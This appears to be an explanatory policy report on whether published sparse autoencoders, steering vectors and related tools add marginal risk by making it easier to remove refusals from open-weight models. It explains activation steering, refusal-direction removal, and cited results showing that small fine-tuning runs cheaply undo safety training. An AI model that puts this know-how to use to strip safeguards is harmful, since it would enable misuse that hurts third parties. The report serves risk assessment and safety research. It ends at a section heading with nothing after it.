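# Do public sparse autoencoders and steering vectors make it easier to strip safeguards from open-weight AI models?

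## What is published alongside an open model, and what does removing its safeguards mean?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known families include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and users can only send them text and read the replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It also notes that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

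Researchers now also publish tools for examining the numbers inside these models while they run, and for changing a model's behaviour by changing those numbers. The main ones are sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and the software for using them. Their makers want to study hallucinations, unfaithful reasoning and attacks on safety training. But a tool that can find and change one behaviour may also work on others, including refusing harmful requests, so publishing these tools might make safeguards easier to strip. How much easier depends on the alternatives, since anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model or reword the request.

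### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text and has not been specifically trained to refuse. The developer then trains it further on conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and often adds a round of training on ratings that favour refusals over harmful answers. This produces the chat version, also called the instruction-tuned version, which most people use.

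This later training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. It adds no separate checkpoint that a request must pass, and it does not reliably erase what the base model picked up from its text. That is why the owner of the weights can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, reviews the experiments on retraining and concludes that safety behaviour installed by fine-tuning is shallow, and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples.)

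"Safeguards" here means the refusals trained into the model itself. A company that hosts a model can add filters and monitoring, but those are not included in the download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai can protect its own hosted service for its model GLM-5.2, but that this protection does not apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

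Removing safeguards means getting a model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. A high compliance rate doesn't mean the answers are useful. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so a model that was poor at chemistry will still be poor at it, and a clumsy intervention can make its answers incoherent. A model may also already answer harmful requests without any intervention. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, so no published tool can make it more compliant on requests like those.

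If a model refuses a request, its owner can fine-tune its weights, change the text it receives (including the opening words of its own reply), or change the numbers it computes between input and output. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are used for the last approach.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The list has 768 entries in the example that Northeastern University's Bau Lab uses in its course notes, and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized model. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. A good deal of evidence suggests that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions. For example, the further an activation lies along the "French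 text" direction, the more the model behaves as if French were called for.

Steering makes use of this. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of research tools for Alibaba's models, writes the operation as

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}$ the chosen direction and $\alpha$ the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The rest of the computation carries on from $\mathbf{h}'$, and the weights stay as they were. The direction added in this way is a steering vector.

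The common way to find a steering vector is to collect some texts that show a property and some that do not, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. For a property like "about dinosaurs", this takes a handful of texts and no training. The software library of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, includes a dinosaur vector of this kind as sample data.

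*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of steering. In one, a model answering in English kept slipping into Chinese. The team found a direction associated with Chinese text and suppressed it, and the slips stopped. In the other, adding a direction for classical Chinese turned a modern story into a literary one. The team also tried to use steering to produce better answers for training, but gave up because steering alone could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes damaged fluency. They found bad behaviour easier to induce than correct behaviour. Removing a refusal may therefore be easy, but the answer that follows may be worse than the unsteered model could have given.

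The refusal direction is the direction along which refused and accepted requests differ most clearly on average. Refusal-direction removal, which hobbyists often call abliteration, alters a model so that it no longer uses this direction.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The subtraction recipe needs someone to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate, fairly simple network that learns a long list of directions from a model's activations. People then try to work out what each direction responds to. This report calls the list a dictionary and each entry a feature.

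The idea rests on the superposition hypothesis, which describes how models store concepts. As *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) explains it, there are many more concepts than dimensions, each concept has its own direction, and only a few are active at any moment. If that is roughly right, single entries of an activation will mix several concepts, and a method that looks for sparse combinations may be able to separate them. He, Shu and colleagues note that other researchers have found exceptions, but they still consider the hypothesis a useful frame.

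A dictionary has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and produces $\mathbf{f}$, a list of $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. In Gemma Scope it zeroes every strength below a threshold that the training has set for that feature; other dictionaries keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and drop the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active feature. Those directions are the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$. Training minimises

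$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The other counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose activations had only two entries, and a dictionary had three features, which people have labelled cats, sailing and cooking. Their directions are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). Let the encoder use the same directions, with no biases and a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A model reads "I like cats", the phrase Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page uses to explain features, and produces the activation (1.96, 2.28). The encoder computes

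- cats: 0.6 × 1.96 + 0.8 × 2.28 = 3.0
- sailing: 0.8 × 1.96 − 0.6 × 2.28 = 0.2
- cooking: −1 × 1.96 + 0 × 2.28 = −1.96

Only the cats feature exceeds the threshold, so the feature list is (3, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.04 that comes from the small amount of sailing the threshold removed.

Steering by adding twice the cats direction gives (3.16, 3.88) and raises the cats reading from 3.0 to 5.0. The sailing reading stays at 0.2 because its direction is at right angles to cats. The cooking reading drops from −1.96 to −3.16, even though only the cats direction was added. With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which is one plausible reason steering a real model so often has side effects.

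Each decoder column can therefore serve as a steering vector, so a dictionary provides many ready-made ones, though their quality varies. A language model usually labels each feature by summarising the passages in which it is most active, and a label that fits those passages may be a poor description of what happens when someone amplifies the feature. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that dictionaries introduce error and miss some features completely, and that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

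People can find the feature they want by searching the labels or, as *Qwen-Scope* describes, by collecting texts with and without the property and seeing which features differ most. But anyone who has collected those two groups of texts can get a steering vector directly, without a dictionary, by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's.

### The main public releases

Until the summer of 2024, work on dictionaries for larger models mostly covered a single layer, and some of it was on closed models that outsiders could not examine. That August, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provided dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and a group led from Fudan University did the same for a Llama model two months later. Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen team released its own suite in 2026.

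| Release | Date | Models covered | Version of the model | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B parameters; a few layers of 27B | Mostly base | Over 2,000 dictionaries, counting variants; over 30 million features in the main release | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 256 dictionaries of 32,000 or 128,000 features | He and colleagues |
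| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Base and chat | Several dictionaries for every layer, up to 1 million features each | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Base, with one exception | 14 groups, each covering all layers | *Qwen-Scope* |

Refusal training is applied to the chat version of a model, so a dictionary made from the base version is trained on little of that behaviour. It may still work on the chat version, since McDougall and colleagues report that adapting a base-model dictionary in this way usually leaves most features usable. Gemma Scope 2 avoids this uncertainty by including dictionaries tuned on the chat models' own conversations. Google DeepMind intends them for safety work, and its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists "refusal mechanisms" among the behaviours that researchers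 can analyse with them. The technical paper's suggested projects include fixing jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and finding new ones.

Terms of use vary. Google DeepMind released both of its suites under a permissive licence that requires little beyond attribution. Qwen's model card for one of its dictionaries forbids using interpretability tools outside scientific research to interfere with a model's capabilities, or to produce harmful content. Such a clause may deter a company, but it doesn't technically prevent anyone from doing these things on their own computer.

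Training these suites takes a lot of computing and storage. Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma Scope 2 used roughly 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much, and has over a trillion trained parameters in total. McDougall and colleagues say that a comprehensive, high-quality suite still takes a lot of resources compared with techniques such as steering vectors. A steering vector for Qwen3-8B is 4,096 numbers. In the Qwen release, a dictionary for one layer of that model has about 64,000 features, each with an encoder row and a decoder column of that length, which comes to more than half a billion numbers. The dictionaries for all 36 layers contain around 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has parameters.

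A single dictionary takes much less time to produce than a full suite. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), from the small developer Kroonen AI, reports about four hours for collecting the activations and training. A large laboratory's release therefore saves users a great deal of time if they need the full suite, but much less if they need only one layer. If a steering vector works just as well, the saving doesn't matter because they don't need a dictionary.

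Most people who look at features do so on Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2, a small early model. It now hosts all four suites in the table and dozens of smaller ones, including a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and vectors, either by meaning or by running their own text through a model. They can also steer hosted models with published features or their own vectors, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* stresses that this requires no setup or specialised hardware. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, which announced the release of the site's code, Lin (2025) mentioned that a few changes to the steering page had been enough to build a prototype for red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for weaknesses.

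### Findings, artifacts and tools

People who worry about "publishing interpretability research" can have quite different things in mind, and the risks are not the same.

The published finding that matters most for safeguards is that refusal has a simple internal form, close to a single direction in many chat models. Nobody can withdraw a finding once it is published, and copying it takes no effort. It is also not tied to one model, since readers can test it on new releases as easily as on old ones.

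A trained dictionary or a computed steering vector is an artifact, a file of numbers. It fits one layer of one model, or close relatives of that model, and someone has to make it again for the next generation. Google DeepMind, for example, had to build a second suite of dictionaries for Gemma 3 because Gemma Scope's were not made for it. An artifact can save its user the work of making it, which is a lot for a full dictionary suite but very little for a steering vector.

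An automated tool is software that carries out the steps for its user. Some tools are general-purpose, such as an open-source library that loads published dictionaries for any use. Its documentation includes Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page, which catalogues the dictionaries available for that model. Other tools have a much narrower purpose, such as a program that removes a model's refusals from start to finish. Tools mainly reduce the skill needed. Their users need not understand the finding behind them, and a well-made tool will often work on new models with little change.

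If Google DeepMind had never released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the finding about refusal would still be in print, and anyone with the Gemma 3 weights could still compute a steering vector from two groups of texts. An experiment in which a steering vector defeats a model's refusals is therefore weak evidence that dictionaries are dangerous. Stronger evidence would show that a dictionary can do something a steering vector, which is easier to make, cannot, or that it lets people remove safeguards who could not have done so otherwise.

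Some users don't need to apply the finding, use the vector or fine-tune the model themselves, because they can download an uncensored derivative, a republished copy of an open-weight model from which someone has already removed the refusals. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of these on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

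## What would count as marginal uplift?

Since people can already download uncensored derivatives, a published dictionary or steering vector may work well and still make no practical difference to misuse. Researchers and governments faced the same problem when debating whether developers should release model weights at all, and they dealt with it by asking about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists.

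*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk. It defines the term as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, so an experiment that only checks whether the model gives it can't show that the model adds risk. Stanford HAI, the institute where some of the group work, calls an MIT study of open models a cautionary tale because it made no comparison with closed models or web search. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies, on misuses ranging from phishing to bioweapons. They judged the risk analysis in six too incomplete to show added risk, though they did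 not call those studies wrong.

### The six steps, applied to a dictionary or steering vector

This kind of analysis starts by naming the threat: who the misusers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. Here the misuser has a chat model that refuses certain requests, and uses a published feature or vector to suppress the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential misusers of open models into four groups. Ordinary users rely on off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams can do full-scale engineering, and well-resourced actors have resources comparable to a model developer's. A well-resourced actor could train its own sparse autoencoder, so a published one would save it some time and money. Any real difference that published tools make is more likely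 to be for people with less skill.

The next step is to work out the existing risk, meaning what the same person could do if nobody had published the tool. They could fine-tune the model, reword the request, compute a steering vector themselves, download an uncensored derivative or choose a model that seldom refuses. The number of alternatives is the main reason to doubt that a dictionary adds much.

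Kapoor and colleagues then look at existing defences. Email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA do so regardless of how a customer's language model lost its refusals. These defences lower the risk from both steering and fine-tuning, so they have little effect on the difference between them. Takedowns are an exception, because a hosting platform can remove an uncensored derivative but has little reason to remove a dictionary that people mostly use for research.

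Kapoor and colleagues then assess the evidence of marginal risk in two cases and reach different conclusions. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, since attackers already had good tools for this and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used open models successfully. That was in February 2024, and the comparison would need to be redone today. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts and had already caused clear harm. A new method can therefore add marginal risk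 even when an older one exists, because it may be much easier to use.

They also ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders can use vulnerability-finding tools too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Developers can similarly use dictionaries to study why refusals fail and to train the next model better, but this doesn't protect models people have already downloaded.

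The final step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For a dictionary, these include whether one trained on the base model works on the chat version, and whether a feature labelled "refusal" controls refusing. The comparison also depends on alternatives such as fine-tuning remaining available. If developers found a way to make fine-tuning difficult, today's comparison would no longer hold, because a steering method that still worked would be more useful to a misuser.

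Kapoor and colleagues state that these steps don't weigh risks against benefits, can't account for risks that nobody has thought of, and don't get the various parties to coordinate. So even convincing evidence that a dictionary adds some risk would not show that Google DeepMind should have kept Gemma Scope private. One would also need to know how much safety research depends on it.

### How governments and developers use the idea

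In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, organised its report on open weights around marginal risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition applies most directly to interpretability tools. Like model weights, a sparse autoencoder can't be recalled once it is public, so the useful question about a new one is what it adds to the findings, files and software that are already public.

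NTIA warned against reading this as permission, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may only appear after its release. This is less of a problem for dictionaries, because the model a dictionary belongs to is usually public already, and a laboratory can compare the dictionary with fine-tuning before deciding whether to publish it.

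NTIA concluded in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not restrict open weights at that time, and should instead build up its ability to monitor them. It did not claim to have measured the risk. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes a passage calling marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify, even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly.

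Since then the idea has become the normal way to frame the debate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that risks from openness should be judged in marginal terms. There is much less agreement about how large the marginal risk is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls estimates of it complex and dependent on context, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

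Developers use marginal comparisons when deciding what to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss by its "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. OpenAI's researchers compared it with closed models and with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes but left the rivals unmodified, which tends to overstate what a new model adds. That bias is sensible for a company deciding whether to release something it can't take back, but it would be a flaw in a study measuring the effect of a tool.

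Companies also use marginal reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out when they will apply which protections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon considers whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft includes current open-weight models in its comparison. Meta applies a stricter causal test, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model. Few interpretability tools could reach such a threshold, because there are many other ways to remove refusals.

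The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* goes further. Williams and colleagues quote it as saying that OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

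Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most scrutiny, and those well below them get a lighter check. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. Testing of open-weight models is limited in general. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

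### Defining uplift for a published tool

These policies deal with risk to society from whole models. For a single tool there is a narrower quantity that an experiment can measure. Marginal uplift is the result a person gets with the tool minus the result that person gets with the best available alternative:

$$U = V_{\text{tool}} - \max(V_1, V_2, \ldots, V_n)$$

Here $V_{\text{tool}}$ is the value of the result with the tool, and $V_1$ to $V_n$ are the values of the results from the other methods available to that person. If $U$ is negative, a sensible misuser ignores the tool, so the uplift is effectively zero.

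Marginal uplift differs from what Tse and colleagues call the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The gap can be very large even when a particular removal tool gives a misuser no uplift, because other tools would have removed the safeguards anyway.

A proper comparison covers the money, time and skill a misuser needs, as well as compliance, retained ability and reach. What a laboratory spent making the tool counts only if the misuser would otherwise have made it themselves.

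Compliance and retained ability have to be measured on the same version of the altered model, because a stronger intervention along a direction may increase both compliance and damage. If a researcher reports the compliance from a strong intervention and the test scores from a weak one, the two figures don't describe the same version.

Reach is the number of people who could remove refusals with the tool but could not before. It is the hardest of the six to measure because it depends on what people know and how much effort they are willing to make, which experiments on models can't show.

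### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we score a method's usefulness to a misuser by multiplying the compliance rate by the ability retained, meaning the share of tasks the original model could do that the altered one still can. This score is roughly the share of harmful requests that get an answer as good as the original model could have given. All the numbers in this table are made up.

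| Method | Compliance rate | Ability retained | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Prompt attack | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Steering with a published dictionary | 80% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Downloaded uncensored derivative | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

Compared with the untouched model, the dictionary raises compliance from 5% to 80% and usefulness from 0.05 to 0.56, an elevenfold increase. A researcher could report these figures truthfully and conclude that the dictionary is a serious threat.

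For someone who can fine-tune the model, though, the uplift is 0.56 − 0.90 = −0.34, so the dictionary adds nothing. Moderate improvements wouldn't change this. To overtake fine-tuning, steering would have to both increase compliance and do less damage. Its usefulness would be 0.70 with perfect compliance and the same damage, and 0.80 with no damage and compliance still at 80%.

The uplift is different for someone who can't fine-tune and has no computer that can run the model, but can prompt or steer a copy hosted on a website. Their best alternative is the prompt attack, so the uplift is 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11. If the same person had a suitable computer, they could run the uncensored derivative, which scores 0.81, and the uplift would disappear again. The same dictionary can therefore have a different uplift for each kind of user, which a single figure would not show.

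The time and effort a method takes can matter even when the results are equally useful. If a better dictionary also scored 0.90 but took ten minutes to use, while fine-tuning took an afternoon, the uplift would be the time saved. That would hardly matter to someone planning a serious attack, but it could determine how many merely curious people bother to try.

The simple product probably overrates methods that damage the model. If a task has five steps that must all go right, and the altered model gets each step right with a probability equal to its retained ability, then it completes the task about 77% of the time at 95% retained ability, but only about 17% of the time at 70%. Answering a single question is a much easier test, and most of the misuse that worries governments involves many steps.

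### Objections to the comparison

Critics of marginal risk object mainly to the baseline. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. This would not be acceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless, and the post argues that there is no reason to treat AI developers differently. Williams and colleagues make the related point that comparing oneself with competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. When that company lowers its standard, the others can follow, and each can truthfully report that it has added little risk.

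A reader's reply to the post shows how small a marginal figure can be even when the total risk is very high. If each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe, the chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Each of the three can therefore say that nearly all the risk would exist without it.

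One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and it warns that under the newer baseline every model may look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The report also gives the counterargument that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

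This objection has less force against interpretability tools than against models. When a company justifies releasing a model by pointing to a rival's unsafe one, its baseline depends on the rival's bad decision. A laboratory that publishes a sparse autoencoder can use fine-tuning and prompting as its baseline. Both became possible when the developer released the weights and would remain possible if interpretability groups withdrew all their published work.

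Home-made steering vectors and abliterated models rely partly on earlier interpretability research. If they count as alternatives to a new tool, researchers can excuse each release by pointing to what earlier ones already made possible. It therefore makes sense to compare a tool with two baselines: fine-tuning and prompts alone, to test what interpretability research as a whole has added, and everything available today, to test what one more release adds.

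Another objection is that small increments add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can raise total risk substantially even if each looks acceptable, and Tse and colleagues repeat the warning. In the LessWrong post's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, so the total rises by 10%. The steps can also be arbitrarily small.

Gains from different ways of removing refusals don't add up like this, because the methods are mostly substitutes. If a model already answers 95% of harmful requests, another method can add at most five percentage points. However, methods may work better together than alone, so researchers should test combinations as well as single tools. Each new tool may also require slightly less skill than the last, and those reductions do accumulate. Models also keep improving, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the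 safety gap widens as models get larger. That widening comes from releasing models, but it means that the same small uplift in removing refusals will matter more for next year's model than for this year's.

The objection most relevant to interpretability tools is that misuse that is already possible is not necessarily easy. Kapoor and colleagues' case of sexualised images shows how much this difference can matter. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could relax its protections without adding to misuse. Two of these concern ease, and they consider both questionable: misusers must know about the riskier alternative and be able to switch to it without much trouble. The 2026 safety report also predicts that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards themselves, and describes takedowns by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to casual misusers.

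The usual reply is that only one person needs the skill. As Tse and colleagues point out, an expert can strip a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. For most of them, this is easier than finding the right feature in a dictionary and applying it sensibly. The reply is weaker for tools that automate the process, and for websites that let visitors steer a model without installing anything. It also depends on people knowing that stripped models exist, and a well-publicised research tool might reach some who don't. Testing this would take an experiment that gives one group of novices the published tool and another only a search engine, then counts how many in each group end up with a model that answers requests the original refuses.

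## How cheaply do fine-tuning and prompts already remove refusals?

Fine-tuning and prompts can remove refusals without relying on interpretability research, and researchers had measured the effects of both well before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024.

### The first measurements

Two groups showed in October 2023 how little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted the replies that scored 5.

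Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the Llama model's replies got the top grade. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised this to 50%, and fifty examples raised it to 80%, but a hundred did no better than fifty. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 89%, for less than $0.20. That is what OpenAI charged to train its closed model, not the cost of fine-tuning Llama, for which users supply or rent their own hardware.

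The group also fine-tuned both models on ordinary public datasets meant to make a model more helpful, with nothing in the data chosen to weaken refusals. This raised the Llama model's rate to between 12% and 19%.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times larger. They spent less than $200 on generating training examples and renting a single GPU. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. Its scores on two tests of general ability each rose by a percentage point, so the training did no visible damage.

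These results are not directly comparable. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, mostly by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a vague or wrong answer still counted as a success. Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful replies, which may partly explain why their Llama model levelled off at 80%.

*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and 30 minutes on one GPU for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 2024.

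### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The danger from a model that never refuses is limited by what the model knows, so Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured both knowledge and compliance in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and checked the replies against expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they tested knowledge and compliance separately and multiplied the results.

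The first is a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also read off which of the four options the model considered most probable, which gives an answer even when the model would have refused. The second test has 1,111 openly harmful requests in the same three fields, and an automated grader decides whether the model complied. If $a$ is accuracy on the first test and $c$ is the compliance rate on the second, the model's effective dangerous capability is

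$$E = a \times c$$

and the safety gap is $E$ after the safeguards are gone minus $E$ before.

To remove the safeguards, the group fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried refusal-direction removal on most of the models. The table gives the biology results for five Llama models, with the gap calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures. The last column shows how another language model rated the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, as a check for damage.

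| Llama model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | $E$, before → after | Safety gap | Trivia quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 | 80% → 58% |
| 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 | 89% → 74% |
| 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
| 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 | 97% → 84% |
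| 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 | 97% → 92% |

The gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70B only because that model already answered 18% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning; the score after fine-tuning rises with each increase in model size. Fine-tuning barely changes accuracy, which suggests that Meta's safety training had left the knowledge in place. Chemistry and cybersecurity follow the same pattern, with gaps that grow from about 0.2 at 1B to 0.59 for chemistry and 0.51 for cybersecurity at 405B.

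Larger models' greater knowledge explains only part of this growth. From 1B to 405B parameters, accuracy rises by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning by about 1.4, so the same 51 fine-tuning examples also worked better on the bigger models. The score overstates small models' knowledge, since guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy.

The study's other family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also shows a wider gap in its larger models, but for a different reason. Much of the widening comes from the larger models refusing more often before fine-tuning. The two smallest models answered about three-quarters of the harmful biology requests as released, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. The 32B and 72B models answered only about a fifth before fine-tuning, and 95% and 92% afterward.

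Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that $E$ is a proxy. It assumes that a model that picks the right option on a harmless question could also write a correct answer to a harmful one, and it omits the loss of quality in the last column, which matters a good deal when comparing methods. When trivia ratings measure retained ability, fine-tuning scores 0.55 for usefulness (compliance times ability retained) on the 8B Llama model and 0.76 on the 405B one. It scores 0.93 on the 7B Qwen model, which lost little quality and answered 98% of the biology requests. A new tool would therefore have plenty of room to improve on this particular fine-tuning run for the 8B Llama model, but almost none for the 7B Qwen model.

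The group also tested whether fine-tuning could weaken refusals by accident, using 50 examples with only safe answers, some of them refusals. The 8B Llama model's compliance with biology requests rose to 74%, slightly higher than after training on the harmful examples, and training on 1,000 safe examples raised it to 86%. Qi and colleagues saw a much smaller effect with harmless data, though the models, datasets and graders all differed. If a model can lose most of its refusals without harmful training data, the need to collect such data is evidently not much of an obstacle.

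### What it takes on newer models

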